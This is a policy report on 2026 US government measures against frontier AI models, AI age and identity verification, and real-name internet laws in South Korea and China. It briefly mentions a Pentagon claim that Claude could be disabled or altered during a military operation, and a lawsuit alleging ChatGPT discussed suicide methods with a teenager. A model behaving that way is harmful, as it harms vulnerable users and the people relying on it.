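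Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Some of these commitments are sensible, and Anthropic may have wanted them anyway. But the government obtained them after blocking the company's best products, without having to defend the block in court.

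The order also cut off foreign governments and companies that had no part in the dispute. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations, so a French engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos again while a bank in Paris could not. This was either a measured way to restore access or favouritism towards American firms, depending on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Either way, a foreign hospital or ministry that relies on a model hosted in the United States should keep a second model that it can run on its own machines.

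### The charge of retaliation

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June letter arrived. The company had allowed the military to use Claude for most purposes but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude endangers national security and the other that national security depends on it.

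After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not hold a veto over military operations. That is a fair reason to choose another supplier, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the department could do so.

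On 27 August Lin ruled that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but government lawyers later largely dropped that claim. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the memo's author emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

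In a separate case on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

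Neither ruling decided whether the June letter was retaliation. Those who suspect it was can point to the timing and to Hegseth, who celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The evidence against retaliation is that the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the government lifted the controls within three weeks, and it soon asked OpenAI to limit a release too.

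The evidence of retaliation is therefore much weaker for June than for February. Lin could infer a motive in February partly because Trump and Hegseth had posted their anger online. Retaliation is harder to prove when officials keep their reasons private. A published test for blocking a model would have helped an honest government too, by letting it show that Fable had failed.

### Is using a model an export?

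Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department controls goods, software and technology that leave the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country, this also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An American laboratory may therefore need a licence to show a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in California.

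This rule fits a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, fairly well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so giving the weights to a foreign employee is probably a release. A chatbot customer sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers, but never receives the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such an exchange counts as a release. In 2016 the department explained that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. That fits its older advice that renting out computing power was not an export. Congress seems to have accepted that reading, since the pending Remote Access Security Act would give the department the power it appeared to assume in June.

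The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, remote access starts to look like a slow release of the technology. But ordinary software carries a similar risk. Engineers can laboriously work out a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export.

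Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something already on the control list, such as certain hacking tools. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would support a ban on particular kinds of answer, while the letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item they would help to make.

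The legal authorities in the letter don't match its scope either. One was a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and the Canadian nurse is not such a user. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That fits an advanced model better but doesn't settle whether using one is an export. The November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't settle that either, because it works through shipments of chips.

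Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers under the export statute. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the law on emergency economic powers protects from control.

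The department lifted the last controls a week after Legion sued, so an injunction could no longer do much for the company. A short order can achieve its purpose and expire before any judge decides whether it was lawful. Drafters could let customers challenge an order after it ends, so that the next official at least knows the limits.

### The review framework

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that was meant to handle such cases by agreement. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners,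 and to help the government choose those partners.

The order also bars anyone from reading this part of it as authority for compulsory licensing. Like the kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act, this clause limits only what officials can claim under the measure that contains it. It did not stop the Commerce Department from imposing a licence requirement under export law.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have a model to themselves. The 30 days end when the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. A developer and the government could in principle restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

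OpenAI was the next company to limit a release. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users who had expected an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

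The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this is licensing in practice. OpenAI could have refused, but Anthropic agreed while its models were still under export controls. The think tank describes a hypothetical government that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. No published rule would prevent this.

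The administration finished the detailed framework around 1 August and did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access. The only record on the legal basis is a draft executive order from May, written more than two months before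 officials finished the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a hacking test would help people train a model to pass it, and foreign spies could use a list of companies with early access to choose targets. But neither reason justifies keeping the whole framework secret. The government could publish who decides, by what date, on what kinds of evidence and how a company can appeal, without revealing any test questions.

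### The case for a power to stop releases

Anthropic's June statement supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument that month in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model that outside assessors had found to pose unacceptable risks, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic has an interest in those conditions because they would have helped it in June, though they would protect its competitors equally well.

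The main argument for such a power is that some releases are hard to undo. A company can withdraw a hosted model in hours, but anyone who has already used it to break into a hospital network keeps what they stole. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. A developer that has spent billions on a model also has strong commercial reasons to judge it safe. Ordinary rulemaking can take many months, which is far too slow for a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately.

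The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers voluntary testing and warns that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably" become a tool of political power. "Inevitably" is too strong, but the worry is reasonable, because a later president inherits the power to shut systems off, along with any vague rules for using it. However, a company can ignore the result of a voluntary test. By the government's account, Anthropic did roughly that when it refused to withdraw Fable.

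A narrow emergency power would address both worries better than either the June letter or voluntary testing alone. It could let officials block a model for a week or two on written evidence, then require an independent technical review and a judge's approval to extend the block. The Center for American Progress proposes something similar, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the president. Officials would still have acted within hours in June, but they would soon have had to prove that the jailbreak was dangerous.

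### Why an off switch creates demand for identity checks

If Anthropic had known each user's citizenship, it could have kept Fable running for Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality. One poorly targeted export letter had given companies a reason to collect passports, though no official had ordered them to.

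The review framework has created a similar demand for customers' names. The government says it is withholding the messages about trusted partners because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the White House's cyber office. Anthropic had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Each step has a plausible security purpose, and together they leave more records of who uses the strongest models and what they do with them.

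Precise switches are usually kinder when the threat is real, because they affect fewer people. But the breadth of the June order also restrained the government, because cutting off American businesses as well as foreigners made the order hard to maintain and impossible to hide. With reliable nationality data, officials could have left the foreign ban in place for years while most American users noticed nothing. The same data would make it easier to exclude a smaller group next time.

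Drafters can avoid much of this by restricting what a model can do instead of who can use it. An order could require a company to disable a model's advanced hacking functions for everyone until the company fixes a flaw, which wouldn't require checking users' passports. If officials must exclude particular users, they can name them and give evidence against each one, as sanctions lists at least partly do.

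The most serious warning sign in an off switch is that officials can use it without a published standard. A reviewer can test a measure by asking whether its text would apply to a rival company's model with the same flaw. The June letter could not be tested this way because it did not describe the flaw. A good measure also states what the company must do to get its model back, so that officials cannot keep adding conditions while its customers wait.

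## Checking the age and identity of people who use AI

AI companies were already asking some customers for identity documents when the nationality order of June 2026 gave them another reason to. OpenAI started with business customers in April 2025, and Anthropic followed with Claude users a year later. Both use Persona, an American company that checks documents for other businesses. They want to stop fraud, hacking and harm to children. Most of their users have probably never had to show an identity document.

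### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic may ask for identification when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. In mid-2026 it gave reporters a narrower account, describing the checks as a way for a small group of flagged users to appeal. The user photographs a physical ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona stores the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but does not keep copies.

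The privacy policy behind these checks took effect on 8 July 2026 and applies only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. CyberInsider notes that the policy gives no specific retention period for documents, selfies or templates of facial geometry, and says only that personal data will be kept no longer than reasonably necessary. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the June order arrived (PPC Land), so the order did not prompt it.

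OpenAI's most common age check starts with a prediction. A model estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they log on and how long they have had the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as sexual role-play and graphic violence. An adult can remove the limits by sending a selfie or an ID to Persona, an identity-verification company. Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age and deletes the images within seven days. Verification also stops the predictions, so a user who doesn't want OpenAI to estimate their age from their behaviour may have to show Persona their face.

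Businesses may have to verify themselves before they can use certain models or features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the requirements as company records, a tax or registration number, a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. When the scheme began, an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The stricter limit makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new company name. It also makes a mistake harder to fix, because OpenAI won't manually override a result or give details of the decision. Rejected customers keep any access they already had.

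The strictest check is for Daybreak, a programme in which OpenAI's models refuse fewer hacking-related requests from vetted security workers. To join, an individual needs a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, according to OpenAI. The check includes a government ID and data on the health of the applicant's device, Biometric Update reports. OpenAI once removed some approved users' access because of a fault in its verification process, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

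| Check | Trigger | What the user provides | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude identity check | Certain capabilities, routine checks, safety or compliance | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie | Persona, with access for Anthropic | No period published |
| ChatGPT age check | A prediction of under 18, or local law | Selfie, ID or both | Persona; OpenAI gets a birth date or estimated age | Images up to seven days; no period given for the age |
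| OpenAI organisation check | Access to certain models or features | ID, sometimes a selfie, business records | Persona for identity documents | Up to a year, by Persona's account |
| OpenAI cyber access | An application for fewer refusals | ID, device signals, details of planned work | Persona and OpenAI | No separate period published |

### What the exposed Persona code showed

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported that Persona had left 2,456 files of readable source code on a test website. The code included 269 kinds of verification check, including one that compared selfies with photographs of politicians, and forms for sending suspicious activity reports to FinCEN. Separately, the researchers found a server called "openai-watchlistdb" whose public security certificates went back to November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks. Many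 readers concluded that Persona was reporting ChatGPT users to the government.

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied this in emails that one of the researchers published in full in *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026). Song wrote that the OpenAI server compared only names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists, stored nothing and contained no facial recognition code. He also wrote that Persona sent no data to FinCEN on OpenAI's behalf, and that the reporting forms were for banks, which file with their own credentials. *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), Persona's own account, adds that no customer data leaked and that anyone who opens the company's dashboard already downloads the same code in a less readable form.

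The researchers were right about what the code could do, but the code doesn't show which features OpenAI had switched on. Some news reports confused the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* referred to "Persona data" on a government-authorised server, although the files were program code. By Celeste's count, Song fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions and partly answered three, but Celeste could not independently confirm the answers. Song did not say whether police can obtain the records of people whom a client screened and rejected.

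Song also disclosed that more than 99 percent of matches against sanctions lists and lists of politicians are false, and that 20 entries cause over 40 percent of the false matches. Someone whose name resembles a listed one may therefore be falsely matched at every company that runs the check. Persona lets clients use facial comparison to clear such people, but this helps only people who agree to a face scan.

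How long Persona keeps data depends largely on each client's settings. Song said the maximum was three years and OpenAI had chosen one year. Song also said data from age checks was deleted immediately, while OpenAI promises deletion within seven days. *We need to talk about org verification*, a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes Persona terms that let the company keep face scans longer if a law or legal process requires it. A court order can therefore override a published deletion date.

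### Age laws that reach chatbots

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring chatbots to check users' ages. The most far-reaching proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April. Medill (2026), a student news service, reported that the bill would make all chatbots verify users' ages, but the version the committee sent to the full Senate requires age checks only for AI companions.

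That text, published by the U.S. Congress, defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show affection, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or present a lasting persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A general chatbot that remembers a grieving user and comforts them every evening might qualify. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Companies would have to repeat the check periodically, and each violation could cost them up to $250,000.

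The revision made the bill harder to misuse for political ends. It removed a clause that would have let the Attorney General issue subpoenas under the act, and it barred regulations that add duties Congress did not expressly authorise. Companies may not share age-check data with "any other entity". But the bill doesn't mention court orders or subpoenas under other laws, and it lets companies keep data as long as needed to "maintain compliance". A cautious lawyer could read that as permission to keep proof of every check for years.

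In June, the House passed its own online safety package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, some about chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

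California has chosen a lighter approach. Its SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and to restrict sexual content for them, but doesn't require anyone to show ID. Under AB 1043, signed in October 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age without having to prove it, and the operating system tells apps only which of four age bands the user is in. The GUARD Act would accept an age from an operating system only if it came from verified identification, so California's unverified age bands would not be enough. If the bill passed in this form, Apple and Google would have a strong reason to start checking identity documents.

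In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks since July 2025 on services that allow pornography or certain other material harmful to children, such as encouragement of suicide. Some chatbots fall outside the act because each conversation involves only one user and the chatbot neither searches the web nor produces pornography. The government promised in February 2026 to bring all chatbots under the act's rules on illegal content. Australian industry codes have covered AI companions since March 2026 and require services that can produce sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages before providing it.

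Australia's separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s contains two safeguards worth copying. Platforms can't make government ID the only way to prove age, and they must destroy the information they collected for the check once it has served its purpose.

The European Union has no general rule requiring chatbots to check ages. Its 2025 guidelines under the Digital Services Act recommend age verification for pornography and gambling, and where national law sets a minimum age. Italy already requires checks for ChatGPT. Italian users who miss the deadline for verifying their age lose their account and can recover it through the payments company Stripe, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. The Stripe check doesn't remove the restrictions meant for teenagers, so an adult may then need a second check with Persona.

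### How far the Paxton ruling goes

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Thomas wrote that states may keep such material from children, that checking age is an ordinary way to do this, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law can pass if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, dissenting, wanted the stricter test that courts normally use when a law restricts speech because of its content.

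The ruling would probably cover a chatbot built to write pornography, but a chatbot that helps with homework or a protest leaflet is different because minors have a right to most of what it produces. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores verify every user's age, comparing the law to checking the age of every customer at a bookshop door. Texas appealed. An age check is more likely to survive in court if it applies to material that the state may lawfully keep from children rather than to chatbots as a whole.

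### What each method reveals

Estimating a user's age from their behaviour or face doesn't require their name. Behavioural estimates use data the AI company already has, but the company must analyse the user's conversations and habits to make them. Facial estimation software compares a picture of the user with patterns learned from photographs of people whose ages are known. The software can run on the user's phone, so that the picture doesn't have to leave the device.

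A document check is more certain but reveals much more about the user. The contractor reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the portrait with a live selfie. It then knows the user's name, face and usually nationality, and which AI company requested the check. According to Biometric Update, Song has endorsed a "double-blind" principle under which Persona "should NOT know what you're doing", even if it briefly has to know who you are. OpenAI's age check partly follows this principle, since Persona doesn't receive the conversations and OpenAI doesn't receive the ID.

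A reusable credential can separate the two more completely with a zero-knowledge proof:

1. A government office, bank or other issuer checks the user's identity once and puts a signed credential on their phone.
2. The chatbot company sends the phone a new random number and asks whether the user is over 18.
3. The phone calculates a proof that it holds a valid credential with an early enough birth date. The proof includes the random number, so nobody can reuse it.
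4. The company checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It learns that the answer is yes, but not the birth date, the name or the signature on the credential.

Because the company never sees the signature, it can't work with the issuer to match records and identify the user. The European Commission's age-verification app, which several EU countries began piloting in 2025, was designed to start with a simpler method. The issuer supplies a batch of signed "over 18" tokens, and the phone uses each one once. Two websites can't link the same user's tokens, but an issuer that kept copies could recognise a token if a website handed it over. The design adds zero-knowledge proofs to prevent this.

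| Method | What the AI company learns | What the checker or issuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from behaviour | A probable age, from data it already holds | No outside party is needed |
| Estimate from a face | A probable age | The face, unless the software runs on the phone |
| Document and selfie | A result or birth date, sometimes access to the images | Name, face, document details and which company asked |
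| Single-use token | That the user is over 18 | Identity at issue; the website too, if records are compared |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the user is over 18 | Identity at issue, but not where the user shows the proof |

Even if a proof of age reveals nothing else about a chatbot user, the company may still be able to identify them from their email address, payment card, internet address or conversations. This privacy also makes cheating easier, since an adult could let hundreds of teenagers use one credential and no website could tell. Designers can limit how often a phone produces proofs, but any limit that relies on a central count of uses brings back some of the tracking.

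Anthropic and OpenAI don't yet accept mobile driving licences in their strictest checks, which verify identity. This makes sense if a company needs to know exactly who someone is, but not if it only needs their age.

### How many adults would have to show ID

OpenAI's public explanation of age prediction gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from some adults of being stuck in teen mode. A rough calculation has to rely on a figure for facial age estimation instead, which an Australian government-funded trial reported in 2025 was about 92 percent accurate for people aged 18 or over.

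Suppose a chatbot has 90 million adult users and 10 million users who are minors, and its age-checking system classifies 92 percent of each group correctly. The system flags 9.2 million minors and misses 800,000. It also wrongly flags 7.2 million adults as minors, so about 44 percent of the people it flags are adults. With an error rate of 1 percent, it would still flag 900,000 adults.

Not all of the 7.2 million flagged adults would need to show a document. If the first check estimated age from behaviour and flagged adults could then take a selfie, a second check with the same accuracy would leave about 576,000 still flagged. The real number would probably be higher, because this estimate assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a 19-year-old student who looks young and asks about coursework could fail both.

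The true number depends heavily on users' ages, because software rarely mistakes a 60-year-old for a teenager. It also depends on how cautious the company is, since a company that wants to let fewer minors through might demand proof from anyone who looks under 25. If 15 percent of the adults were aged 18 to 24, an accurate system would flag nearly all 13.5 million of them by design. OpenAI also updates its predictions over time, so an adult it classified correctly in March could still have to prove their age in June.

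### Breaches and the fear of a general identity layer

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had attacked a customer-service contractor and might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Contractors had used the photographs to review appeals over age decisions, so the users at risk included adults who had sent in a document because an age check had misjudged their age. If the company in the example above kept the documents of all 576,000 adults, it would hold about eight times as many.

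Earlier that year, hackers took about 72,000 images from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated. About 13,000 were selfies or identity documents that users had submitted for verification. Tea said it had kept these files to comply with law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. If Tea had deleted them after each check, they would not have leaked.

Persona's February exposure was much less serious than either breach because it involved no customer records. Discord still ended its trial of Persona that week.

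The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has concerns about the GUARD Act beyond the risk of leaks. It argued that the original bill would have forced companies to keep identity data or collect it again for each periodic check, and the revised bill still requires periodic checks. The bill now allows more methods, but EFF objects that they all link users to their real-world identities through a bank, an app store or an operating system. Millions of Americans lack a current ID or an account at a major bank. Companies would also face a large fine for admitting a minor and none for rejecting an adult, which would encourage them to turn people away, as similar incentives do in banking.

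EFF has a good case that the bill would encourage a general identity layer, one verified identity that many services rely on. Once Apple or Google had checked a document to satisfy the chatbot rule, any other app could request the result with almost no extra effort. Defenders of the bill can fairly reply that one check on a phone is safer than 50 copies of a passport at 50 companies. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the phone shares. An age band reveals very little, while a permanent identifier would let companies, or a government that obtained their records, connect a person's accounts. Such an identifier would also make it much easier for a government to introduce a real-name rule.

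### The case for checking

Parents whose children died or harmed themselves after talking to chatbots watched the committee approve the GUARD Act, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. In one widely reported case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in them. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and a box that asks whether the user is over 18 won't stop many of them.

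Age checks let a company give children extra protection without restricting adults too. But they don't help a suicidal 19-year-old, and some safeguards, such as refusing to give suicide methods and offering a crisis line, make sense for everyone. The case for age checks is therefore strongest for products that are risky mainly for children, such as sexual role-play. The Record reports that critics fear the bill could also keep children from using chatbots for homework.

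Parents may also disagree with lawmakers about what is good for their children. EFF points out that a family might want a chatbot to help an isolated teenager practise conversation, which the GUARD Act would forbid. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) makes a similar objection to another federal bill.

The case for identity checks is better for dangerous capabilities. If a company bans a hacker by email address, the same person will probably return within minutes, and a passport check makes that slower and more expensive. Daybreak also lets OpenAI give legitimate security workers more help than it would offer an anonymous user. A well-funded attacker can still buy a stolen identity or rent a verified account, so the check is most useful against less organised offenders. It's also easier to justify for a few thousand people who want hacking tools than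 for everyone who wants to use a chatbot.

### Signs that the checks are spreading

Companies can widen an identity check without announcing a new one. Anthropic promised, in what appears to be an earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude*, that verification data would stay between the user, Anthropic and its contractor Persona, apart from valid legal demands. The version that also covers businesses replaces Persona with "our fraud prevention partners" in that promise and omits a sentence about deleting data within set limits. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as hiring a second contractor. The page still says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies, but it doesn't name the other partners that may handle verification data. A law could require companies to name every recipient and notify users before adding one.

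Using one age credential across services is harmless if each service gets a new answer that it can't match with the answers other services receive. A reviewer can test this by checking whether two companies could recognise the same person by pooling their records, which would mean the credential works as an identity number.

A system that proves a user is over 18 can be extended to prove citizenship or residence in the state, and passports already show nationality. Zero-knowledge proofs make such an extension more tempting because officials can correctly say that the user reveals only one fact, even though one fact is enough to exclude a group. A measure should therefore list the attributes that a service may request, and only the legislature should be able to add to the list.

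The logs a regulator requires are the easiest sign of state control to check. A company can show that it complied by keeping the result, date and method of each age check, without keeping an identity document, an image of the person's face or a record of which conversation led to the check. A regulator that asks for more should have to explain how it would use the extra data, such as a teenager's selfie kept for two years.

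## Real-name registration for internet and AI services

A real-name rule requires users to give their names so that the authorities can find whoever wrote something, whereas an age check can work without anyone learning the user's name. In one version of the rule, readers see the author's real name. Governments usually choose another, in which readers see a nickname while a website, contractor or government office keeps the record that connects it to a person.

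Facebook's company policy long required users to show their real names publicly. In November 2010, Facebook took down "We are all Khaled Said", a page named after a man killed by Egyptian police, because its administrator used a pseudonym. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* reports that the page disappeared on the day of the parliamentary election, when it was asking its more than 400,000 followers to document electoral fraud. Facebook restored the page after someone in the United States agreed to stand in as administrator.

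A nickname would have hidden the administrator's identity from other users, but not from anyone with access to the company's records. South Korea required this second version of real-name registration, in which users can post under a nickname but the company holds their real names, on its largest websites for five years. Several research teams measured the results.

### South Korea's law of 2007

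South Korea first required real names on election websites, because politicians worried about rumours. A broader law took effect in July 2007, after a series of anonymous attacks on private individuals. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *2010 Heon Ma 47, 252 (consolidated)* (2012), the ruling that ended this law, describes how the system worked. Before someone could post, the site usually had a credit agency confirm their name and resident registration number, the national identity number. They could then write under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity data while the post was online and for six months afterwards, so it had to keep the data indefinitely if nobody deleted the post.

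The law at first covered 35 sites, which were portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In October 2008 the actress Choi Jin-sil died by suicide, and relatives and friends said online harassment had distressed her. *More Limits Planned on Internet Anonymity* (Kim, 2008) reported the next day that officials were moving to extend the checks. A decree of January 2009 lowered the threshold to 100,000 users for every kind of site, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. The government could do this without a new law because the act allowed any threshold down to 100,000.

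### Did people behave better?

The best evidence for the law comes from Cho and Kim (2012), *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. On a large portal's politics forum, where people used nicknames, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16 percent in the 60 days before the law to 3.71 percent in the 60 days after it. The share had risen over the same part of 2006. It hardly changed on a newspaper forum that already displayed real names.

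The fall in the share of posts with swear words was real but small, about 1.5 fewer in every hundred. Over six months the share fell further, but the monthly number of these posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351 because the forum became much busier. The presidential election of December 2007 probably explains much of the extra traffic. Among people who had sworn before the law, Cho and Kim found that infrequent posters swore less afterwards but heavy posters swore more, so part of the overall fall may have come from a change in who was posting.

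Other studies found smaller effects. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) compared a community portal before and after the law and found less abuse in replies, but no reduction in the posts that started discussions. According to the regulator's figures, reported second-hand in The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective*, 13.9 percent of messages were malicious in 2007. A year later the figure was only 0.9 lower, probably in percentage points.

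Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, even found more abuse on sites with identity checks. They studied 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign, when some sites had dropped the checks. On sites that kept them, 18.1 percent of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5 percent on the others. This makes a large lasting benefit from the checks hard to believe, though it doesn't show that they caused abuse, because only five sites still used them and those sites may have had angrier readers to begin with.

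Evidence that the law silenced people is also mixed. Woo and colleagues found fewer posts, fewer participants and more deletions. Lyou's *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* reports fewer comments on the portal Daum and suggests a chilling effect. On the politics forum Cho and Kim studied, daily posts fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, but participation recovered within months. None of these counts can show whether the missing posts were insults or criticism of the government.

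### The breach and the ruling

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Officials said the hackers had stolen data on about 35 million users, according to AP's *SKorea* (2011). That equals roughly 70 percent of South Korea's population. However, the figure counts everyone registered at either site, and the company did not yet know how many accounts the hackers had reached (The Korea Times (2011)). The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers, which people could not simply replace as they could a password.

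The real-name law, which critics often blame for the breach, was only partly responsible. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before 2007. The law made this mandatory and required sites to keep the data. After the breach, the big portals announced they would stop storing the numbers, according to Korea Information Society's *South Korea dropping real-name internet ID system* (2011).

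The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law on 23 August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks could serve it, but found that police could already trace most offenders through internet addresses and that sites could remove illegal posts. The court also found that the law "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers", and that the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts.

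The law was also easy to avoid. Google switched off uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean setting instead of checking names, so Koreans changed their country setting and kept posting. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who lacked a registration number could not post on Korean sites.

The ruling gave people less anonymity than it might seem, because the court assumed in its first argument that police could still find them. On the same day, the court dismissed a challenge to the rule that let investigators ask companies for user data, according to PSPD's *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012). In 2022 the court upheld identity checks on public bodies' message boards by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

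### China's route to a national network identity

Chinese phone companies have had to register buyers of new SIM cards since 2010. In December 2011, Beijing's city government ordered microblog users to register their real names, which affected people all over China because Sina Weibo was based in Beijing. By the deadline in March 2012, only about 19 million of Weibo's 300 million users had complied, according to Caragliano. The company restricted the other users for a few days and then gave up.

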